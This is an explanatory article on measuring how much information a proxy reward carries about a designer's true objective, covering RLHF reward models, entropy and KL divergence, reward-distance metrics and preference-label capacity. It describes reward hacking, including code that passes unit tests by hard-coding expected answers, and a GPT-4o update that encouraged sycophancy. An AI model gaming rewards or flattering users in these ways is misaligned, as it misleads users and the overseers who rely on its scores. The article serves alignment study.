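# Mutual information between a proxy reward and the true objective

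## Proxy rewards, true objectives and the basic information measures

Mutual information is the number of bits of information that one variable carries about another. It comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Many AI systems learn by maximising a numerical reward, which usually stands in for something the designers care about but cannot write down. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, use mutual information to try to measure how much of that true objective the reward captures.

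The true objective, r*, is the reward function that expresses what the designer wants. Nobody can observe it directly. Training instead uses a proxy reward, r̂, which is a function or score that stands in for r*. This notation comes from *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). The paper explains that designers use a proxy because human preferences are too complex to codify. Preferences are also expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026). Nobody has a simple algorithm that scores truthfulness or safety.

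Training a system to imitate human demonstrations avoids the need for a reward, but it limits the system to what people already know how to demonstrate. A reward on outcomes lets the designer ask for a result, such as a cure for cancer, without knowing how to achieve it, and Marklund and colleagues attribute much of the promise of very capable systems to this. Designers therefore keep the reward and accept a proxy, such as a set of unit tests for code, the verdict of another AI model, or a network trained on human judgements.

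### From human comparisons to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) produces a proxy of the last kind. A well-documented case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Although the model is long obsolete, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) still presents InstructGPT's three training stages as the typical pipeline.

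OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers. They wrote example answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 training prompts. This supervised model was the starting point for the later stages. The labelers then ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt in a separate set of about 33,000. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four outputs yield 6 and nine yield 36. Records of which of two outputs a judge preferred are called preference data.

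The team then trained a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an output and returns a single number. The number has to come from somewhere, since the labelers only ever said "this one is better than that one". The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, supplies the link. It assumes that each output has a score and that the probability of preferring output A to output B on prompt x depends only on the gap between their scores:

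P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r̂(x, A) − r̂(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is −ln σ(r̂(x, winner) − r̂(x, loser)). Suppose the network scores A one point above B. If the labeler chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the labeler chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training changes the network's parameters to shrink or reverse the gap.

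The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so their zero point is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every score would not change any predicted choice. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point so that the labelers' demonstrations had an average score of 0.

The labelers whose judgements trained InstructGPT's reward model agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In a separate experiment, the team trained reward models on some groups of labelers and tested them on the group left out. The models predicted the choices of labelers in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the held-out group with 69.6%. These figures don't measure the gap between the labelers and the users who wrote the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the labelers could only guess what those users had meant, so the labels may be missing some of the true objective before training begins.

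In the last stage the reward model takes over from the people. The supervised model becomes a policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs for each prompt, and reinforcement learning changes it so that its outputs score higher. The team used about 31,000 prompts here, with no human labels at all. In its standard form the policy π maximises

E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

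where E is the average over prompts x and outputs y that the policy generates, and π_ref is a frozen reference model, here the supervised model. The KL term measures how far the policy has drifted from that reference (the formula for it comes below), and β sets the price of drifting. InstructGPT's designers added the penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. They also tried mixing in some of the original pretraining objective, to protect the model's performance on other tasks.

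The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the reference model's odds between any two outputs by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their scores. A gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7 when β = 1, and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. If the gap was an error in the reward model, the policy with the smaller β makes that mistake almost every time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns more generally that seemingly minor errors during reward learning can grow once a policy optimises against the reward model.

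The procedure worked by the measure its developers chose, since labelers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams keep updating the preference data and reward models, so RLHF is better thought of as a continuing process. The proxy can also combine several signals, and the combination can go wrong even when each signal looks useful. For example, in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that its changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement with the user).

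### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true objective, or that damage it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal treatment in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if switching from some policy to another raises expected reward under the proxy and lowers it under the true objective.

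Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy gives a reward of 1 for the attic and 0 for the other two rooms. A robot that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen gets a proxy reward of 0 and delivers a true value of 2. If it cleans only the attic instead, its proxy reward rises to 1 and the true value falls to 1, so this pair is hackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is not hackable, as long as the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, because no choice of rooms beats another under this proxy while being worse for the owner.

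Hackability means that reward hacking is possible, but whether it occurs in a particular training run depends on which policies the optimiser finds. The definition is also all or nothing and compares only rankings of policies, so measuring how much information about r* a proxy retains requires a unit of information.

### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

The unit is the bit, and the place to start is uncertainty. The entropy of a random variable X is the average number of bits needed to identify its value:

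H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)).

The sum runs over the possible values x, and p(x) is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because its tosses are more predictable. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0 bits, and *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) concludes that flipping it gives no information.

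The number of bits needed to identify an outcome can be understood literally as the length of a message that reports it. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives the example of a race between eight horses, whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/64 for each of the other four. A fixed-length code needs 3 bits to report the winner. Using shorter codewords for the likelier horses can reduce the average to 2 bits, which equals the entropy, and no code that can be decoded unambiguously has a lower average.

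Now suppose a friend watches a fair coin toss in another room and reports the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten, whichever way the coin landed. Call the toss X and the report Y. After hearing "heads", the listener faces a 90–10 uncertainty in place of a 50–50 one. Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains in this way:

H(X|Y) = Σ p(y) H(X|Y = y).

Here it is 0.47 bits, since either report leaves the same doubt. Mutual information is the amount by which the uncertainty has fallen:

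I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

For the friend's report, the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, so a report that is right 90% of the time gives only a little over half the information in the toss.

Mutual information is symmetric, I(X;Y) = I(Y;X), so knowing either the toss or the report reduces uncertainty about the other by the same amount. This follows from the entropy of the pair, H(X,Y) = H(Y) + H(X|Y). Substituting it into the definition gives I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), which stays the same when X and Y are swapped. In the example, 1 + 1 − 1.47 again gives 0.53. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when the variables are independent.

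Mutual information also doesn't depend on how outcomes are labeled. A friend who always says the opposite of what happened still conveys the full bit, because a listener who knows this can reverse the report. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes on information theory, a one-to-one change of a variable leaves its mutual information with any other variable unchanged. Adding a constant to every score of a reward model is one such change.

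KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)).

Witten (2018), in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, explains the KL divergence through a mistaken theory. Q is what the theory predicts, P is how the world behaves, and the divergence is the rate at which observations count against the theory. If someone believes that a coin lands heads 90% of the time but it is actually fair, KL(P ‖ Q) is 0.74 bits per toss. If they believe the coin is fair but it actually lands heads 90% of the time, it is 0.53 bits. The divergence is therefore not symmetric, unlike an ordinary distance. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. In the RLHF penalty above, P is the policy and Q is the reference model. Work on training usually uses natural logarithms,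 which give the result in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Mutual information is itself a KL divergence. Take the true joint distribution of X and Y, and compare it with the distribution that would hold if each kept its own probabilities and had nothing to do with the other:

I(X;Y) = KL(P(X,Y) ‖ P(X)P(Y)).

For the coin and the friend's report, this again comes to 0.53 bits. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, this form does not require discrete variables. That makes it useful for rewards, because reward-model scores are real numbers.

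One theorem does much of the work in arguments about proxies. Let the friend pass the report on to a second friend, who also garbles it one time in ten and has no other view of the coin. The second report Z carries only 0.32 bits about the toss. The data-processing inequality makes this general. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y),

because whatever Z reveals about X must already have been in Y. No processing of a signal, however clever, adds information about its source.

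RLHF has the structure of such a chain, since the true objective influences the labelers' comparisons and the comparisons shape the reward model. If the comparisons were the only source of information about r*, no choice of architecture or loss function could give r̂ any information about r* that they lacked. But InstructGPT's reward model began as a version of GPT-3, which had learned from a large amount of human writing that also contains information about what people want. The inequality applies only when the middle link includes every such source.

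Marklund and colleagues likewise use I(r*; r̂) to quantify how much information a proxy contains about the objective. In the coin example, this information can be expressed as a share. The friend's report holds 0.53 of the coin's 1 bit, so it preserves 53% of the information about the toss. It is less clear what it means for a training signal to preserve a given share of an objective, because one can count bits about the value of a randomly drawn output or bits about the whole reward function, and the two counts differ. Wang and colleagues treat the proxy as a lossy compression of the objective, and lossy compression can keep most of the information but lose the part that is needed.

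## What the mutual information between proxy and objective measures

"The mutual information between the proxy and the objective" can mean either of two quantities, and a proxy can have a lot of one and almost none of the other. Output-level information holds both reward functions fixed and treats the output as random, so it is the number of bits the proxy gives about the value of a single output. Function-level information treats the reward functions themselves as random, so it is the number of bits the proxy gives about the objective as a whole.

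### Bits about an output, bits about an objective

Output-level information requires a reference distribution D, meaning a distribution over outputs, usually that of the model before optimisation. Draw an output Y from D, and note its true value r*(Y) and its proxy score r̂(Y). The output-level information is

I(r*(Y); r̂(Y)) = Σ p(v, s) log₂ [p(v, s) / (p(v) p(s))],

where p(v, s) is the probability under D that an output has true value v and score s. The question it answers is how much uncertainty about an output's value disappears, on average, when someone learns the output's score.

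The mutual information can change completely with D, even when the two reward functions stay the same. Suppose the proxy for correct code is a set of unit tests, and half of a model's programs are correct. If all the correct programs pass and all the others fail, the test result carries 1 bit about correctness. If a second model's programs all pass, half of them because they hard-code the expected answers, the result carries 0 bits because it is the same for every program.

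In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy relative to a reference distribution. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it seems to capture the objective on some base distribution of behaviour. In their traffic simulator, the true objective is a short total commute and the proxy is average vehicle speed, a reasonable choice as long as people drive the way they typically do. Their definition lets the proxy be arbitrarily wrong about behaviour that the base policy never produces, and output-level information doesn't reflect those errors either.

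When outputs are responses to prompts, mutual information should be measured within each prompt and then averaged over prompts, which gives I(r*; r̂ | X), where X is the prompt. A reward model's scores have an arbitrary zero point that can differ between prompts, because the Bradley–Terry loss never compares outputs across prompts. Suppose that each of two prompts has a bad output worth 0 and a good one worth 1, and that a reward model scores them 0 and 1 on one prompt but 1 and 2 on the other. Within each prompt, the score carries 1 bit of information about the value. Pooling the four outputs reduces this to 0.5 bits, because a score of 1 could then correspond to either value.

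Function-level information requires a prior, which is a probability distribution over the reward functions that the designer might have, together with an account of how each one would lead to a proxy. The formula has the same shape:

I(r*; r̂) = Σ p(r, q) log₂ [p(r, q) / (p(r) p(q))],

but r and q now range over whole reward functions. It answers a different question: how much would someone who did not know the designer's objective learn about it by studying the entire proxy? Someone who already knew the objective would have nothing to learn, since H(r*) would be 0.

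Marklund and colleagues use the function-level version, and they interpret it as a minimum length for the designer's instructions. Suppose the designer puts information about r* into a message M of k bits, such as a compressed set of comparisons, and the agent builds the proxy from M alone. Then r* affects r̂ only through M, and the data-processing inequality gives

I(r*; r̂) ≤ I(r*; M) ≤ H(M) ≤ k.

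A proxy with a million bits of function-level information therefore needs a message of at least a million bits. If the message's length can vary with the objective, the bound on its average length is lower by log₂(I + 1) + log₂ e, which is only about 21 bits here.

The two quantities can differ widely. Suppose a designer wants either long answers or short ones, with equal probability, and the training team rewards length in both cases. The proxy is the same whichever the designer wants, so the function-level information is 0. But the output-level information is as high as it can be, because an answer's length determines its value under either objective.

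The opposite can also happen: function-level information can be high while the score of a single output carries almost no information about its value. If each of a million possible outputs is good or bad according to a separate fair coin flip, the objective has an entropy of a million bits. A proxy with the correct verdict for 10,000 outputs and random verdicts for the rest has 10,000 bits of function-level information. But it agrees with the objective on only about 50.5% of outputs, so the score of a randomly drawn output carries about 0.00007 bits about its value.

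### The preserved share

Dividing the information by the entropy of the objective gives the preserved share:

I(r*; r̂) / H(r*).

Statisticians call this ratio the uncertainty coefficient, or Theil's U. It runs from 0, when the proxy is independent of the objective, to 1, when the proxy determines it. In the million-coin example, the ratio is 1% at the function level and 0.007% at the output level, so a claim that a proxy "preserves 1% of the objective" is ambiguous unless the level is specified.

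The ratio works when r* has a limited number of possible values. It fails when r* is continuous, because identifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits. Suppose the true value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the proxy reports which quarter of the range it falls in. The mutual information is 2 bits however finely an analyst records the true value in the cases below, but the ratio changes. With 8 levels, the entropy is 3 bits and the ratio is 67%. With 1,024 levels, the entropy is 10 bits and the ratio is 20%. With about a million levels the ratio is 10%, and it approaches 0% as the number of levels grows.

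Differential entropy, the usual extension of entropy to continuous variables, replaces the sum with an integral over probability density. It doesn't give a meaningful share because its value depends on the unit of measurement. For a uniform variable between 0 and 1, the differential entropy is 0, so computing the share would require division by zero. Rescaling the same values to run from 0 to 10 gives a differential entropy of 3.32 bits and a share of 60%, while rescaling them to run from 0 to 0.5 gives −1 bit and −200%.

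One can fix the number of levels in advance, but the share then depends on that choice as much as on the proxy. It is better to report the mutual information in bits, or to measure how large an error remains once the score is known, as the theory of lossy compression does.

### Four outputs and three proxies

Even when the mutual information is well defined, it may not be what a designer needs. For example, suppose four equally likely outputs have true values 0, 1, 2 and 3, so H(r*) is 2 bits. Three proxies each score the outputs differently, and a system chooses the output with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

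| Proxy | Scores of the outputs worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 | Bits about the true value | Average true value of the top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| B | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.81 | 3 |

The true value determines the score in each case, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the score. Proxy A has two equally likely scores, which gives 1 bit. Proxy B has four, which gives 2 bits. Proxy C has two scores with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, which gives ¼ log₂ 4 + ¾ log₂ (4/3) ≈ 0.81 bits.

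Ranking the proxies by mutual information gives B, A, C, and ranking them by the results of maximising them gives the reverse order, C, A, B. Proxy B has all the information about the four outputs, but a system that maximises it does worse than one that picks at random, which would average 1.5.

Relabelling a proxy's scores one-to-one leaves its mutual information with the true objective unchanged, just as a friend who always reports the opposite of a coin toss gives as much information as one who always reports it correctly. If a function f gives different scores different labels, then f(r̂) can be computed from r̂, and r̂ from f(r̂). By the data-processing inequality, neither can carry more bits about r* than the other. Proxy B is a relabelling of the true objective, r̂ = 3 − r*, so it carries as many bits about r* as r* itself.

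The argument applies equally to the true values, because mutual information is symmetric. Swapping the values of the best and worst outputs leaves all three proxies with the same number of bits, though the top choice under C is now worth 0. Raising the value of the best output from 3 to 3,000 doesn't change the number of bits either. That number depends on how the proxy divides the outputs into groups and how likely each group is, not on which group is the good one or how much it is worth.

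Function-level information has the same property. If r̂ = −r*, the proxy carries the full H(r*) bits about the objective, yet an agent that maximises the proxy minimises the objective. High mutual information is therefore not enough to show that a proxy is good, though low mutual information can be evidence against it.

Real-valued scores make the problem worse. An untrained reward model with random parameters will almost certainly give the four outputs four different scores, so it carries the full 2 bits at the output level, although no information about anyone's preferences went into it. At the function level it carries 0 bits, which is correct. A trained reward model also seldom gives two outputs exactly the same score, so on any finite list of outputs its exact output-level information will usually be the maximum. A useful estimate has to group nearby scores or assume that they have similar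 meanings.

### Recalibrating the score

The repair for proxy B is to find out what its scores are worth. Draw outputs from the reference distribution, get their true values from a trusted judge, and replace each score s by the average true value of the outputs that have it:

g(s) = E[r*(Y) | r̂(Y) = s].

Under proxy B, the score 3 becomes 0 and the score 0 becomes 3, so the top choice is now worth 3. Under proxy A, the two scores become 0.5 and 2.5, and under C they become 1 and 3, so their top choices don't change.

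The outputs with score s have an average value of g(s), so the best rule on average that uses only the score is to choose the score with the highest g. After recalibration, proxy B must do at least as well as A and C, because their scores can be computed from B's. But neither A nor C is a processed version of the other, and comparing them by mutual information is still misleading, because A has more bits than C but its top choice is worth less.

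Recalibration also requires labels, and the number varies a great deal. Someone who suspected that proxy B was either correct or reversed could find out which with a single comparison. For the untrained reward model, they would have to label every output separately, which would make the scores unnecessary. Both proxies have 2 bits of mutual information with the objective, so the number of labels each needs is a much better guide to which one is useful.

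The averaging can also lose information. Suppose outputs with one score are always worth 1.5, while outputs with another are worth 0 or 3 with equal probability. Both scores become 1.5, so the new score no longer distinguishes safe outputs from risky ones. This doesn't matter to someone who wants the highest average, but it matters to someone who must avoid outputs worth 0. The repair also works only for outputs like those in the labelled sample, and a system that optimises the new score may produce outputs unlike them.

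### Correlation and pairwise accuracy

Other measures of agreement between a proxy and an objective do depend on direction. Pearson correlation, ρ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two variables follow a straight line. Laidlaw and colleagues require a proxy to have a positive correlation with the true reward under the base policy, partly to exclude a proxy equal to −r*. Maximising that proxy lowers the true reward, but they would not call this reward hacking, because nobody would have considered −r* a reasonable proxy.

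For variables with a joint Gaussian distribution, a two-dimensional bell curve, correlation and mutual information are linked by an exact formula. Learning r̂ reduces the variance of r* to a fraction 1 − ρ² of what it was, and the entropy of a Gaussian variable falls by half the logarithm of the reduction. Hence

I(r*; r̂) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²).

A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 0.21 bits, and a correlation of 0.9 to 1.20 bits. Knowing the proxy score still leaves 87% of the original standard deviation in true values at a correlation of 0.5, and 44% at 0.9. The formula contains ρ², so a correlation of −0.9 also gives 1.20 bits.

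Outside the Gaussian case, correlation and mutual information can disagree entirely. Suppose answers are equally likely to be too short, about right or too long, the proxy scores these lengths as −1, 0 and 1, and only answers of about the right length have any value. The correlation between the proxy and the value is exactly 0, but their mutual information is 0.92 bits, which is the full entropy of the value. Recalibrating the proxy would therefore turn it into a perfect score.

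Pearson correlation also falls when a proxy ranks outputs correctly but spaces their scores wrongly. If the four outputs score 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the correlation with the true values is 0.82, even though a system that maximises the score will always choose the best output.

Pairwise accuracy is the probability that the proxy ranks a pair of outputs the same way as the true objective, so it depends only on order. Ouyang and colleagues measured it for their reward models, using labelers' choices in place of the true ranking. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so without ties it equals twice the accuracy, minus 1. In the Gaussian case, the accuracy is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, which gives 67% at a correlation ρ of 0.5 and 86% at 0.9.

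These two measures stay the same under any increasing transformation of the scores, while reversing a perfect ranking lowers the accuracy from 100% to 0%. Neither measure depends on the size of a mistake, so ranking an output worth 0 above one worth 3 lowers the accuracy exactly as much as ranking an output worth 2 above one worth 3.

### Distances between reward functions

Researchers in reinforcement learning have also designed distances between reward functions, meant to be small when one function can safely replace another. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It compares functions of the form R(s, a, s′), the reward an agent collects when it takes action a in state s and moves to state s′. The usual way to evaluate a learned reward was to train a policy on it and watch what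 the policy did. But suppose the user prefers state A to B and B to C, and the learned reward also ranks A first but puts C above B. The agent will still go to A, so the test won't reveal the error until A becomes unreachable and the agent heads for C instead of B.

EPIC compares the reward functions directly, in two steps. It begins by removing potential shaping, which means adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. Over a whole journey these additions cancel, except for a term that depends only on the starting point, so they can't change which policy is best. To remove them, EPIC replaces R(s, a, s′) by

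R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. It then computes the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), between the two adjusted rewards. The correlation is taken over a coverage distribution of possible moves, which has the same role as the reference distribution D. The result is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

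When the reward depends only on the resulting state, the adjustment subtracts the average, and EPIC becomes the Pearson distance between the original rewards. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this shortcut to test whether CLIP, a model that matches images with text, can serve as a reward model. With the same shortcut, we can calculate EPIC for the four outputs, alongside the other measures. In the table, ties count as half correct, and the second-to-last row gives the worst possible loss.

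| Measure | Proxy A | Proxy B | Proxy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Pearson correlation | 0.89 | −1 | 0.77 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 83% | 0% | 75% |
| EPIC distance | 0.23 | 1 | 0.34 |
| Worst loss from a switch that the proxy allows | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average true value of the top choice | 2.5 | 0 | 3 |

All the measures except mutual information put proxy B last, but they also put A ahead of C, even though C's top choice is the best output. The reason is that C has a larger worst loss. If a system switches outputs whenever the proxy's score does not fall, under C it might move from the output worth 2 to the one worth 0, because C scores them equally, and lose 2. Under A, it can lose at most 1. C is better for a system that searches until it finds the top score, while A is safer for one that might stop anywhere.

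Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, take this kind of worst case as the standard that a distance ought to meet. Their name is short for Standardised Reward Comparison. A STARC metric removes potential shaping, and also differences that vanish when one averages over the states an action might lead to. It then rescales both rewards to the same size and measures how far apart they are. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under the two functions. If π₂ is at least as good as π₁ under the second function, then

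J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂),

where U is a constant and d is the STARC distance. The left side is the loss of true reward from the switch, and the bracket is the whole range of true reward that any policy could achieve. Skalse and colleagues prove a matching lower bound too, so some switch always does damage in proportion to the distance. The distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies in the same order. For a single choice among outputs, this requires one function to be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

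EPIC has a weaker guarantee. The loss from optimising the wrong reward R_B instead of the true reward R_A is at most 16K · ‖R_A‖₂ · D_EPIC / (1 − γ), where ‖R_A‖₂ is the size of R_A and K is the largest factor by which an optimal policy makes some move more likely than the coverage distribution does. If such a policy makes a move that the coverage distribution excludes, no finite K exists and the bound doesn't apply. Skalse and colleagues add that a reward function can be very large even when the range of achievable reward is tiny, so the bound may allow a loss of nearly that whole range.

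In their experiments, they compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with the loss from optimising the wrong function, and a STARC metric with the same choice of norms had a correlation of 0.856. But a STARC distance depends on how the environment responds to actions, and it is hard to estimate in large environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between two rewards that differed only by potential shaping was about 0.9, when it should have been 0. The estimates still put all four comparison rewards in the expected order.

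Mutual information is too sensitive to potential shaping, which can reduce the information between the proxy and true rewards for individual moves without changing the best policy. This can happen because shaping adds different amounts to different moves, so it isn't a relabelling of the scores. When a language model's whole answer gets one score, shaping adds a constant for each prompt, and measuring mutual information within prompts removes its effect.

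All of these measures require knowing r*, and Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison with the true reward is rarely possible outside benchmarks. It is also unclear which transitions to compare the rewards on. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike those in their training data, where the learned rewards are inaccurate. A narrower distribution would avoid these transitions, but optimising a policy against the learned reward may lead the policy to them.

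### The case for zero mutual information

Mutual information can't distinguish a proxy from its reverse, but one reason to prefer it to correlation is that it captures relationships that correlation misses. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives an example in his 2022 post *Why Agent Foundations?*. He imagines the designers of a secure electronic device, who worry that it leaks secrets through stray radio signals. They arrange for the radio signal to have zero correlation with the signals inside the device, but an adversary still recovers information about the internal signals by using more complicated statistics.

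For example, suppose the secret is a single bit. When it is 0, the device emits a pulse of +1 or −1 with equal probability, and when it is 1, the pulse is +2 or −2 with equal probability. The average pulse is zero in both cases, so the correlation is zero, but anyone who looks at the size of the pulse can tell what the secret is, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the designers had made the mutual information zero, the radio signal would have the same distribution whatever the secret was, and no analysis of it could reveal anything about the secret.

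Wentworth calls a definition like this a "True Name", meaning a mathematical formulation robust enough to survive strong optimisation pressure. He argues that mutual information is a counterexample to the belief that every measure must fail under such pressure (Goodhart's law). He also argues that alignment researchers should look for equally robust definitions of goals, agents and human values.

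The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it supports mutual information as a test for the absence of a signal, and the designers of a reward want a signal to be present. If the mutual information is zero, no way of using the score can beat ignoring it, whereas two bits means that some way of using it would help. The adversary in Wentworth's story can search for that way. A system trained to maximise a reward can't, because its training treats the highest score as the best one. So although zero mutual information is a reliable warning about a proxy, a high value doesn't offer comparable reassurance.

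A comment on *Why Agent Foundations?* points out that two variables can have zero mutual information and still be dangerous in combination with a third. Suppose a device's electricity use is a random bit, and its radio signal is 1 exactly when that bit differs from the secret key. Neither carries any information about the key on its own, but together they reveal it. Similarly, two proxy signals could each carry zero bits about the objective but determine it together, so discarding every signal that scores zero on its own may lose useful information.

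Another commenter observes that a True Name protects only against clever use of the channels the designers have modelled, not against a channel they overlooked, such as the device's vibrations. A third criticism is that the analogy with keeping secrets from an adversary fits containing a hostile AI, whereas alignment is supposed to produce a system that isn't hostile.

The longest exchange is about whether zero is attainable. A commenter, TLW, argues that nobody can confirm zero mutual information from a finite sample, and that exact zero has no chance of occurring in a physical system. For example, if two independent fair coins are flipped three times each, both may come up heads, heads, tails. The true mutual information is zero, but the estimate from the sample is 0.92 bits. One reply is that engineers work with tolerances, and that a thick enough lead wall can reduce the leak below any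 level that matters.

Wentworth replies that such small errors aren't the problem, because Goodhart's law is about failures to generalise, not imprecision. If a proxy is within ε of the true objective for every possible output, then maximising it loses at most 2ε of true value, because the proxy can undervalue the best output by at most ε and overvalue the chosen one by at most ε. TLW fairly answers that this does not address the difficulty of estimating mutual information. Wentworth's guarantee also depends on closeness in value, which bits don't measure. Proxy B has every available bit but is wrong by 3 about both the best output and the worst. A constant score has no bits, yet it satisfies the guarantee if the true values are all within ε of that constant.

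## How much information preference data can carry

What a designer wants reaches a reward model through people. A labeler forms a judgement about two outputs and records it as a label, and training turns many labels into a reward model. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats the human part of this route as a communication channel with limited capacity. Write J for the labeler's judgement and L for the label. The data-processing inequality then gives

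I(r*; L) ≤ min{I(r*; J), I(J; L)},

so a label can carry no more information about the objective than the narrower of the two links lets through.

More labels can make up for information lost between J and L, but not for information lost between r* and J. Suppose a designer wants answers that cite real sources, but the labelers have no time to look the sources up. They would give the same labels if the designer wanted sources that merely look real, so any number of their labels carries 0 bits about which of the two the designer wants. This information is lost between r* and J. Information is lost between J and L when, for example, a labeler sees the right answer but clicks the wrong button.

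### The length of the designer's message

The designer's message must be at least as long as the proxy's function-level information, k ≥ I(r*; r̂). Marklund and colleagues apply this bound to preference data by treating the data set as the message. If the training system generated the pairs of outputs itself, only the choices come from people, so the pairs needn't count towards the message's length. The message from n two-way choices is then at most n bits long.

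The bound is slightly weaker when the message can vary in length, because the length also carries information. Suppose the designer has one of seven equally likely objectives and signals it by sending nothing or one of the strings 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. The agent can identify the objective every time, which takes 2.81 bits of information, yet the average message is 1.43 bits long.

A long message can carry little information about the objective. If labelers choose by flipping coins, 100,000 labels take 100,000 bits to transmit but carry no information about it. A realistic estimate has to start with how much information a single label carries.

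### The bits in one comparison

For a given pair of outputs, the label's information about the objective is

I(r*; L) = H(L) − H(L | r*).

The first term is the uncertainty about the label before the judge gives it. The second is the average uncertainty left for someone who knows the objective, which is the judge's noise. A two-way label has at most 1 bit of entropy, so it can carry at most 1 bit of information about the objective. It carries the full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand and the judge makes no mistakes.

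Suppose the two answers are equally likely and the judge picks the output that is better under r* 75% of the time. Each label then carries 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits, so 100,000 labels carry at most about 19,000 bits, or 2.4 kilobytes, which is roughly a page of plain text.

| Judge's reliability | Bits per label | Most that 100,000 labels can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 | 2,900 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 | 18,900 bits |
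| 90% | 0.53 | 53,100 bits |
| 99% | 0.92 | 91,900 bits |

These totals assume that the judges' mistakes are independent and that both labels were equally likely beforehand. If it was already 90% likely that the objective favoured the first output, a label from the 75% judge carries only 0.07 bits. A label comparing a good answer with gibberish is very reliable but carries almost no information, because it is so predictable.

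*Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) estimates that human feedback in RLHF carries about 1 to 2 bits per comparison. This is too high for ordinary preference data, because a two-way label can carry at most 1 bit. Reaching 2 bits would take at least four possible answers and a judge who hardly ever erred. The paper uses its estimate to predict how many comparisons would close the gap between the distinctions an AI can represent and those a human can. Its formula divides the gap by 2 bits per comparison, so if labels carried 0.19 bits, the required number would be about ten times larger.

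### Estimating reliability from agreement

Researchers can measure how often judges agree, but they can't directly measure how often a judge is right, because r* isn't observable. If two judges are independently right with probability q each, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Two judges who are each right 75% of the time therefore agree only 62.5% of the time.

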